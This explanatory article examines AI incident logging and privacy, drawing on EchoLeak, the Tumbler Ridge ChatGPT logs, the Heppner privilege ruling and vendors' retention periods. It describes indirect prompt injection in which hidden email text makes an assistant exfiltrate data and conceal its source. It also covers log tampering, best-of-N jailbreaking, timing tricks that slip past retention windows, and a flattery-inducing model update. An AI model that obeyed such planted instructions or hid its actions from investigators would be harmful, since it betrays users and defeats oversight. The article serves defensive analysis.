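# AI Incident Logs and the Privacy of Intimate User Data

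## What an AI incident log contains

When an AI system contributes to harm, investigators try to establish what the system received, how it processed that material and what it then did. Their main evidence is the log, a record that software writes as it runs. A chat assistant's log is mostly the conversation. The log of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser or an email account, also includes the pages and messages the agent opened and the actions it took. People ask these systems about symptoms, marriages and debts, so the log needed to explain an accident often contains details of someone's private life. Companies, courts and legislators disagree about how much of the log to keep, how long to keep it and who may open it.

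### Basic terms

A widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Harm includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares competing definitions and notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near harms. The choice of definition influences which events people monitor, report and investigate.

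An activity log records everything that goes into and comes out of an AI system. It includes the user's prompts, any material the system retrieved, its replies, its tool calls (commands that search a mailbox or send a message, for example) and its reasoning trace (the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer). The log contains both content (what somebody said, showed or wrote) and metadata (information about it, such as the time, the account, the model version and the name of the tool). Either can be intimate data, meaning records of a person's health, sexuality, emotions, relationships, home life, thoughts or brain activity. For example, metadata showing that an account wrote to a cancer clinic at three in the morning can reveal something about the user's health without including the message itself.

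The retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it. A legal hold requires the company to keep specified records past that period because of an investigation or a lawsuit.

Companies can also keep records in less identifying forms, which offer different levels of protection. Suppose a clinic writes to a patient about a test result. If someone blacks out the name, address and date of birth, the letter is de-identified, though a colleague who knows of the patient's rare condition might still recognise the person. If the clinic replaces the name with "patient 4471" and keeps a list matching numbers to names, the letter is pseudonymised, because anyone with the list can still look up the patient. A count of several thousand such letters sent in a year is anonymous data, provided nobody has a reasonably likely means of tracing it back to a patient.

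### Matching records to causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask which records an investigator needs to test a particular explanation of an incident. They draw on human factors research in aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from one person's slip to an organisation's practices. They sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups.

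System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that assembles prompts, filters text and connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page designed to trick the agent. Cognitive errors are observable failures by the agent, which Ezell and colleagues divide into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They stress that these labels do not imply a humanlike mind. They then link each kind of record to the causes it can help identify.

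| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Yes | | |
| User prompts | | Yes | |
| External information, such as web pages and emails | | Yes | |
| Logs of scaffolding components | Yes | | |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and artefacts | Yes | | |
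| System settings and access to the model (mainly for re-running the incident) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information, such as version, permissions, state and errors | | Yes | |

Within the activity log, only reasoning traces, responses and actions, and metadata are relevant to cognitive errors. Models also restate what the user and the user's correspondents wrote in their reasoning traces and responses. A company that deleted prompts and the emails the model retrieved to protect privacy, but kept the reasoning traces, would therefore still hold some of that private content.

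The scheme separates some kinds of evidence a little too neatly. It counts user prompts only towards context, but an investigator also has to read the request to decide whether an agent misunderstood it. Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence too, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the model's answer, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge.

The framework separates what goes into an incident report from what a company holds for investigators who ask. Activity logs may identify people, so the report would include a redacted version, or only harmless parts such as tool outputs that contain nothing about the user. It would also include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documentation and a description of each tool, including what the tool collects about its users. For investigators, the company would by default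 store complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, along with timestamps, location data, component identifiers and "anonymized" user and session identifiers. Those user and session identifiers are really pseudonyms if the company can still link them to accounts. The company would also keep change logs for each model version and details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

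Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that a company could extend when an incident needs further investigation. They would allow longer storage from the start for agents that help with financial decisions, have access to users' accounts or view material about weapons. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. It may be impossible to investigate their incidents fully.

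### EchoLeak and the limits of public information

Very little of this material reaches the public, as the case of EchoLeak illustrates. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by retrieving their emails, files and chat messages. An outsider could send an employee an email with instructions that looked as if they were meant for the human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and send confidential material to the outsider's server, without anyone clicking anything. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for text that arrives as data but that the model treats as a command.

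*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the discovery to January 2025, when the research group Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and public disclosure followed on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, so EchoLeak was a hazard under the OECD's definitions, although Ezell and colleagues discuss it as an incident.

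INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Its one-sentence official description adds only that command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. From public sources, Ezell and colleagues could name a likely factor of each kind but could not fully explain any of them. Copilot's scaffolding failed to catch the malicious input and the harmful output, but its full design is not public. An attacker's email sat in the inbox, but there was no good account of which emails would work. The model may have failed to tell the hidden command from the user's request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures probably need different fixes. To tell them apart, an investigator would want the email Copilot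 ingested, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. To judge whether the patch was adequate, the investigator would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, describes the email and lists what could have leaked: the entire chat history, anything Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as users' names. Even the finders did not know how Copilot's retrieval engine selected emails, because Microsoft had not published how it worked. The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, so the answer on the employee's screen would not have pointed to the email, and an investigator with only the visible conversation would have missed the cause.

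Attackers have since adopted the general method. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three similar methods against Copilot, collectively called ReLeak.

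### A worked example: the clinic letter

An invented session illustrates the choice of fields. A woman has connected an assistant to her email account and asks it to go through her unread messages and list anything she must answer before her appointment on Friday. One message, which looks like a newsletter, contains hidden text instructing any assistant that reads it to forward the latest letter from a medical sender to an outside address. The assistant forwards a letter from a fertility clinic that contains her test results, her partner's test results and the consultant's name.

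| Field | What an investigator learns | What it reveals about the user | What it reveals about the clinic | What it reveals about third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | She asked for a list and did not ask the assistant to forward anything | She has an appointment on Friday | Nothing, unless she names it | Anyone she happens to mention |
| Retrieved email (newsletter and letter) | The wording and apparent sender of the hidden instruction; which letter the assistant read | Her test results, treatment and contact details | Its name, its staff and the treatment it offers | The partner's results; the newsletter's sender, who may be an innocent person with a hijacked account |
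| Reasoning trace | Whether the model took the hidden text for the user's wish, or noted a conflict and went ahead | A paraphrase of her results, plus guesses about her that may be wrong | That she is its patient | Guesses about the partner |
| Tool call | The search terms, the message sent and the destination address | That a medical letter has left her control | Its email address, and the whole letter if the log stores attachments | The outside recipient; the partner's results if the log stores attachments |
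| Timestamp | The order of events, and how soon the forwarding followed the newsletter | When she was dealing with her treatment | When it sent the results, if the log keeps the letter's own date | Little alone; more beside the partner's own records |
| Model version | Whether a recent update had weakened a defence, and who else had the same exposure | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The model version is easy to justify keeping, because it helps an investigator and contains almost no personal information. The body of the clinic letter is a harder choice, because its usefulness depends on how the attack worked. Here an investigator could apparently manage without it, since the tool call already identifies the message and its destination, and the hidden instruction is in the newsletter. If the instruction had been to send whatever was most sensitive, the letter's text would help explain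 why the model chose it over a bank statement. If someone had broken into the clinic's own mail system and placed the instruction in the letter's footer, a log set to drop all medical text would have lost the evidence of what caused the incident.

Six fields would leave gaps in any case. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) drew on 23 experts to identify 17 elements that a report on an attacked agent should cover. Several would matter here, including what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, since an attacker might have planted the instruction there weeks earlier. Another is the difference between the autonomy the design allowed and the autonomy the agent exercised, for example whether it could send mail without asking and whether it did so this time. A third is whose permissions it was using at the time.

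### The case for complete logs

The main argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows beforehand which field will matter. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, data sources and other agents while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Manipulated text may also be in the model's working context only briefly and leave no trace, so they want the full context kept in tamper-proof storage.

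Even a developer with every record can struggle to name a cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the fault in combination. A company that had logged only the changes it considered risky would have had little evidence for identifying the cause.

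A company also cannot safely wait for an alarm before it starts recording, because by the time a person complains, the session is over. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks developers to build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and reasoning traces that include rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.

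*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A log can contain every word of a session but omit the permissions behind an action, which the paper treats as separate from the action's inputs and results. Most agents also write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The attacker in the clinic case might have had the assistant delete the record of its own actions.

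### The case against

A complete log is worth stealing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what one may contain: the full task, intermediate reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access credentials. With EchoLeak, an outsider could have taken the chat history, among other things. Once the clinic letter is in the log, someone can steal it from there too, and the clinic and the patient may not know the copy exists.

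Even if a log is never stolen, people with legitimate access can misuse it. An engineer might look up an acquaintance, or a manager might read what an employee asked about an illness. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools as one way other people can see a user's conversations.

Courts and police can also compel a company to hand records over. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that chat histories had figured in 12 legal cases. That count includes only the cases reporters found. The Post, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), calls chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police and opponents in civil suits can seek. Every conversation a company has not already deleted is open to a similar demand.

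The last objection is that people may withhold information from a chatbot if they expect strangers to read the conversation. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that people often turn to chatbots for help with health, legal worries and emotional support. Someone who leaves out their drinking or thoughts of suicide may get worse help. This harm is the hardest of the four to measure, and a list of court cases does not establish it. If it is real, it also weakens the argument for complete logs, because logs of guarded conversations are less useful to investigators.

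### Missing context and privacy

Much of the information investigators lack is outside the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical context, such as changes in an agent's task or permissions, from organisational context, such as changes to a design, known safeguards and the approvals behind a release. Different companies often hold different parts of this context. In the clinic case, one firm might hold the reasoning trace, the email provider the delivery records and a third firm the model's version history. Organisational records raise few privacy problems, because a company could keep its change logs and approval records for years without storing anything about the woman or her clinic.

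The guidelines that Sidhu and colleagues propose for what a log should contain conflict with each other. Companies should record enough inputs, outputs and settings to trace the sequence of events, but they should also collect only what is strictly necessary and avoid health data unless it is essential. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, and add that it can be unclear which data will later prove important for judging how severe a harm was. The rule about health data is particularly hard to apply to an email assistant, whose maker never set out to collect any. The letter entered the log because the assistant opened it. As another safeguard, Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies either obtain informed consent or rigorously anonymise the data. The user can consent for herself, but her partner and the consultant never dealt with the assistant. Anonymisation is also difficult,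 and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from pseudonymised or aggregated records.

One compromise is to vary the level of detail. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) accepts that redacted traces may make a root cause harder to find, and recommends a secure audit mode under strict controls instead of constant full logging. That would suit a recurring fault, but it would be little help with the clinic letter, which would have left the mailbox before anyone had a reason to switch the audit mode on.

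Pustozerova and colleagues would instead separate the evidence a company preserves from the information it discloses, and disclose different levels of detail to the public, to engineers trying to reproduce the fault and to a court. The separation also matters for security, because an attacker might provoke an incident at a company with a duty to report in order to force confidential material into the report. For standardised reports, they prefer fixed categories to narrative, with each category broad enough to cover many incidents. The woman would be one of many people under "health information sent to the wrong recipient", but might be the only one under "fertility clinic letter forwarded by an email assistant".

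## The Tumbler Ridge conversation logs

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The case has led to 41 lawsuits and a court order to publish her conversations with some redactions. It involves separate disputes over whether OpenAI should have kept the conversations, whether it should have acted on them, and who may read them now.

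### From the ban to the lawsuits

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the plaintiffs dispute this, claiming that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

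Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but according to O'Leary, the company discovered this account only after the police released the shooter's name.

On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. The B.C. government (2026) put the number of wounded at 27. Five days after the attack, the FBI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) that OpenAI had located two accounts it believed were hers, according to CJDC-TV's *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026). On 20 February, the public learned of the ban when The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had considered alerting the authorities months before. On 6 March, a Canadian judge gave OpenAI 14 days to hand over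 records from both accounts. CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) notes that the officer who applied for the order did not believe OpenAI was under investigation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter to the town dated 23 April. He said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Newton, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*). On 29 April the law firm Edelson filed seven suits in federal court in California, with claims including negligence, wrongful death and product liability (Edelson, 2026). People who were at the school filed thirty more on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued later that month. Its attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the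 shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

### The ruling on secrecy

By the autumn the logs were part of the court dispute, and OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep them sealed. Corley refused on 3 December. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that the defendants had not shown the specific, compelling reasons required to outweigh the tradition of public access to court records and the policies favouring disclosure. She called a "blanket" sealing request "particularly inappropriate" because media coverage had already made many of the conversations public. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about them that autumn.

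OpenAI's lawyers relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that limits when a service provider may disclose the contents of users' electronic communications. Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind, where a company carries messages between people. With a chatbot, the company's own software writes the replies, so lawyers can argue over whether the company is a carrier or a party to the conversation. This matters because the Act allows disclosure with the consent of either the sender or the intended recipient. Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, so a company could try again with a fuller argument. If it succeeded, the ruling would affect much more than sealing, because US courts have generally read the Act as barring providers from handing over message contents in response to a civil subpoena. People injured by a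 chatbot's user might then struggle to obtain that user's conversations.

The company also invoked British Columbia's privacy law. Corley dismissed this as a "vague reference" and observed that the motions had been pending for more than a month without any person or body from the province asserting a privacy interest. The provincial government opposed sealing. The lack of objections is weaker evidence for private individuals, because relatives or classmates whom Van Rootselaar may have discussed with ChatGPT would have struggled to object to passages they had never seen.

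Finally, OpenAI argued that publication could affect the police investigation. Corley replied that the RCMP had not asked for the material to stay sealed. CJDC-TV reports that an officer did ask the Canadian court for secrecy in the RCMP's March application for the records, saying early disclosure could influence the investigation and the coroner's inquest and could inspire copycat attacks. But that request covered the police's own application, and the RCMP did not raise the same concerns in California.

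Corley allowed the plaintiffs' proposed redactions of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly gave practical guidance on weapons or explosives. The parties must meet within 14 days to draft a narrow proposal for filing those passages under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact "potential minor sexual content". She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, and that its alleged replies to sexual prompts are part of that issue.

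This is the most difficult part of the ruling for privacy. The passages are among the most intimate in the logs, and the person who wrote them is dead. The lawyers and the court could also have used them as evidence under seal. Publication mainly benefits people outside the case, such as parents and legislators who want to judge the product's behaviour for themselves. As of 6 December the release has not happened, but Corley has ordered it for 8 December.

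### Whether OpenAI should have called the police

The sealing decision did not settle whether OpenAI is liable. In November, the company's lawyers moved to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argued that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT served some users, including Van Rootselaar, as a kind of therapist. According to McIntyre, the defence replied that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists under California law.

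OpenAI has changed its rules for referring accounts to the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the old standard, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Under the revised criteria, O'Leary wrote, there may be a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary said that if OpenAI discovered the banned account today, it would refer the account to the police.

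The letter says that OpenAI began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. It does not mention any review of accounts the company had already banned. Solomon asked for one in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister wanted OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

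A lower threshold would also mean reporting more harmless people to the police. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. If its checks catch 90 of those and wrongly flag one in every 100,000 other users, the police receive about 5,000 mistaken reports along with the 90 correct ones. These figures are invented, but any service this large has the same problem because attackers are so rare. A mistaken report could bring armed officers to the home of a novelist, or of someone who had described a frightening thought to get help with it.

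Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued for more transparency rather than more police reporting. Published thresholds and referral counts would help outsiders judge a company's policy without exposing anyone's conversations. But they would not have warned anyone in Tumbler Ridge. Referral is easiest to justify when trained staff have read the conversations and think the danger is real, which the plaintiffs say happened in June 2025. If they are right, the failure came after detection, and scanning more users' chats would not have fixed it.

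### What deletion after 30 days would have destroyed

The lawsuits concern what OpenAI did with the conversations and what ChatGPT wrote in them. The plaintiffs' evidence depends on how long the company stored the conversations, though their main complaints do not. If OpenAI had deleted every conversation after 30 days, a common period in the industry, with no exception for banned accounts, the conversations that led to the ban would have been gone by the end of July 2025, more than six months before the shooting. Whether the second account's conversations survived would have depended on how quickly someone stopped the deletion.

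| Date in 2026 | Event | Oldest surviving conversation if nobody had stopped deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | The shooting | 11 January |
| 15 February | The FBI tells the RCMP about the two accounts | 16 January |
| 6 March | A judge orders OpenAI to produce the records | 4 February |
| 20 March | The 14-day deadline expires | 18 February, so nothing from before the shooting |

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said shortly after the Wall Street Journal report that police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI companies, according to Seek Your Sounds. Such a legal hold could have preserved the last few weeks of conversations but could not have recovered those from 2025.

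Investigators would still have had much other evidence. The RCMP seized phones, laptops and memory cards, and had taken 80 witness statements by early March. The devices might have held screenshots or other traces of the chats. If OpenAI had kept its account records and internal messages, they could have shown that the company banned Van Rootselaar, when it did so and who argued for calling the police. Those records would have been enough to establish that the company had noticed Van Rootselaar and had not warned anyone.

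Without the logs, it would have been much harder to establish whether the decision was reasonable. A reviewer's note of "no imminent planning" is difficult to assess without the conversation the reviewer read, and so is a colleague's memory that the threat looked credible. The product liability claims would have been even harder to support, because they depend on ChatGPT's exact replies. OpenAI would also have had little basis for saying that its new criteria would catch the account, and Solomon's request to reassess a year of flagged messages would have been impossible to carry out.

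A company could delete most conversations after 30 days and keep only those its systems flag. That would have preserved the exchanges that led to the ban, with little loss of privacy for other users. It might not have preserved conversations from the second account, which OpenAI did not connect to the banned user until after the shooting. Investigators also need to examine what the company's systems failed to flag at the time, and this rule would delete those conversations.

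Investigators also cannot tell from the conversations alone why OpenAI did not call the police. They need the referral criteria in force in June 2025, the reviewers' notes and the messages between staff and managers. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) says the coroner's inquest will examine how AI factored into the events. The inquest would need the same records.

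### Chats as evidence in other US cases

Most people whose chats reach a court have not been banned or flagged by anyone. The cases The Washington Post counted in August 2026 included ordinary civil disputes as well as criminal cases. *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes this use of chats as an AI incident because it exposes sensitive information and has contributed to arrests and convictions. Under that classification, an investigation of one AI incident can cause another by using private chats as evidence.

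The leading ruling on whether such chats are confidential is Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*. Prosecutors charged Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers argued the documents were privileged, meaning the government could not use them.

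Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that are confidential and made to obtain legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these conditions. Claude is not a lawyer, and the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff considered the purpose of the chats a closer question, but decided it against Heppner because no lawyer had told him to use Claude. The results did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. Even information his lawyers had given him lost its protection once he typed it into Claude.

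Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this too, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

The decision is narrower than some commentary suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out that Judge Rakoff applied long-standing principles and did not hold that using AI automatically waives privilege. He left open whether a chatbot used on a lawyer's instructions could count as the lawyer's agent. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* adds that business versions that promise confidentiality may be treated differently, and pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected AI-assisted work product.

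Shorter retention by Anthropic would not necessarily have helped Heppner, since the agents found the documents among his own belongings. The privacy policy hurt him more because it undermined his claim to confidentiality, whether or not anyone at the company had read them.

### Altman's "AI privilege"

Altman suggested a different rule in June 2025, saying that society might need an "AI privilege" and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The argument is that people already ask chatbots the questions they would ask a professional, often because they cannot afford one, and should be able to speak as candidly. A privilege would limit the use of chats as evidence, but it would not by itself require a company to delete them or stop its staff from reading them.

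One reply is in Rakoff's opinion. Quoting Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*, Rakoff wrote that recognised privileges depend on a "trusting human relationship", which for a lawyer's client means a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline. OpenAI's position in the Tumbler Ridge cases makes this objection harder to answer. Its lawyers argue that the company has no psychotherapist's duty to protect others because neither it nor ChatGPT holds a licence. A privilege modelled on medicine would protect conversations with ChatGPT as if they were with a therapist, while the company disclaimed a therapist's responsibilities.

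Another objection is that the privilege would shield the company as well as the user. ChatGPT's replies are central evidence about whether the product was defective, and a broad privilege could keep them out of court. Existing privileges limit this problem in two ways. The client or patient can waive them, and they generally do not apply when that person sues the professional. Neither limit would clearly help the Tumbler Ridge families, who are suing over someone else's conversations. Whoever represents Van Rootselaar's estate might get to decide whether to waive the privilege. California also has an exception for dangerous patients, but it depends on whether the therapist had reasonable cause to think the patient dangerous. OpenAI and the plaintiffs already disagree about what OpenAI's reviewers should have concluded.

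Legislators could draft the privilege more narrowly, so that a user could invoke it against prosecutors or opponents in a lawsuit but a company could not invoke it in a case about its own product. The families suing OpenAI could then still obtain Van Rootselaar's conversations, while someone in Heppner's position could keep his notes from the government.

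## How long AI companies keep conversations and who reads them

A legal privilege can protect a conversation only while a copy exists, and companies usually decide how long to keep one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish fixed retention periods for many kinds of chat. Meta instead decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis", according to a privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

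### The published periods

The consumer rules for the first three companies come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta (2025) gives firmer retention periods for one product, the voice assistant on its Quest headset. The table shows the rules as of late 2026. Its last row covers businesses, many of which build a model into their own software through a connection called an API.

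| Kind of record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | In the account, where the user can delete them at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Case by case; up to 1 year for Quest voice transcripts |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons; de-identified copies may remain | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal reasons, disputes or policy violations | Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years | Case by case |
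| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans, unless flagged | 72 hours | Case by case |
| Chats flagged for abuse | No separate period; the security exception applies | Up to 2 years | No separate period for consumers; longer storage where abuse prevention requires it | Case by case |
| Safety-classifier scores | Up to 30 days by default for API customers | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged | No separate period | Case by case |
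| Chats used for training | No separate period | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats, detached from the account | Up to 1 year for Quest transcripts, and for recordings if the user allows storage |
| Business data | 30 days by default for most API services; no text after answering under zero data retention | 30 days by default for the API; zero data retention by agreement, with limits for the strongest models | Zero data retention only if the customer takes specific steps | Outside its consumer policies |

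These periods start at different times. OpenAI's 30 days for an ordinary chat begin when the user deletes it, so a chat that nobody deletes can stay in the account for years. Anthropic's 30 days for API data begin when the company receives or generates the text. The rule for consumer chats lets users largely decide what evidence survives. Someone planning to hurt another person can delete their chats, and a month later the company may have no copy, while someone who came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot may well have left every conversation in place.

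Retention periods for temporary chats also vary. techyes' *Meta ai incognito chats* gives 30 days as the minimum for Claude's incognito chats, whereas Anthropic promises its business customers deletion within 30 days. Users who want a conversation deleted need to know the maximum retention period. The same article reports that Meta is introducing its own Incognito Chat, and that a court in a lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to store conversations "indefinitely", overriding the normal schedule.

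### Short storage by default, longer if flagged

Anthropic stores API customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days. Automated systems called classifiers score each exchange to estimate whether it breaks the usage policy. If they don't flag the exchange, Anthropic deletes it within that period. If they do, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

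The argument for this design is that most conversations are harmless, so most people's are kept only for the short period. The longer period applies to a small group, but some of them will have done nothing wrong, such as a nurse who asked about overdoses. A score can also be kept for five years after its conversation is deleted. During that time, the nurse's score may still make her look dangerous, and nobody can check it against what she wrote.

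Sending feedback can lead companies to store a user's data for longer. Anthropic keeps data associated with thumbs-down feedback for five years. Google collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats along with a complaint, even if the user has turned history off, and keeps the reviewed material for up to three years.

Thirty days is long enough for many sudden failures to come to light. If an agent deletes a folder or emails the wrong person, someone will often notice within hours. An unwanted purchase is less certain to be noticed in time, because the customer may not see it until the next monthly card statement. Slow harms are the least likely to surface within thirty days. Bad tax advice may not cause trouble until a year later, and in Tumbler Ridge about eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

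Suppose a man asks a health app on 1 March whether he can stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, and is wrongly told that he can. He has a stroke on 20 April, and his daughter discovers the app in June. If the app reached its model through an API with 30-day storage, the model company would have deleted its copy of the conversation by the end of March. If he had instead used a temporary Gemini chat, it would have been deleted by 4 March. An ordinary Gemini chat would still exist in June under the default setting, as would an ordinary ChatGPT conversation unless he had deleted it.

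Anthropic keeps chats longer than 30 days if its systems flag them as violations of the usage policy. Its classifiers probably would not have flagged this chat, because the man broke no rule. He asked a reasonable question and the model gave a dangerous answer. Staged retention therefore preserves evidence of misuse much better than evidence of malfunction.

It also loses the misuse that the classifier fails to recognise. Suppose a service handles 1,000 harmful conversations a day and its classifier catches 95 per cent of them. The company deletes the other 50 after 30 days, although engineers would need them to improve the classifier. Nor can engineers use the flagged conversations to estimate how many the classifier misses, since these include only what it already recognises.

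A company could also keep a random sample of unflagged conversations. OpenAI may do so for automated safety review under one of its business arrangements. Sampling helps measure common failures but is unlikely to preserve any particular case. In the invented service, sampling one conversation in 10,000 would save one of the missed conversations about every 200 days.

The 30-day window lets Anthropic re-examine messages after they are sent. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each message may look unremarkable alone, but the pattern is obvious when a system examines them together. An attacker who knows the window's length could spread the requests over several months.

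### What zero data retention rules out

Under zero data retention, the company does not keep conversations for any period. Automated checks still run, but they evaluate each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described how such checks can miss someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

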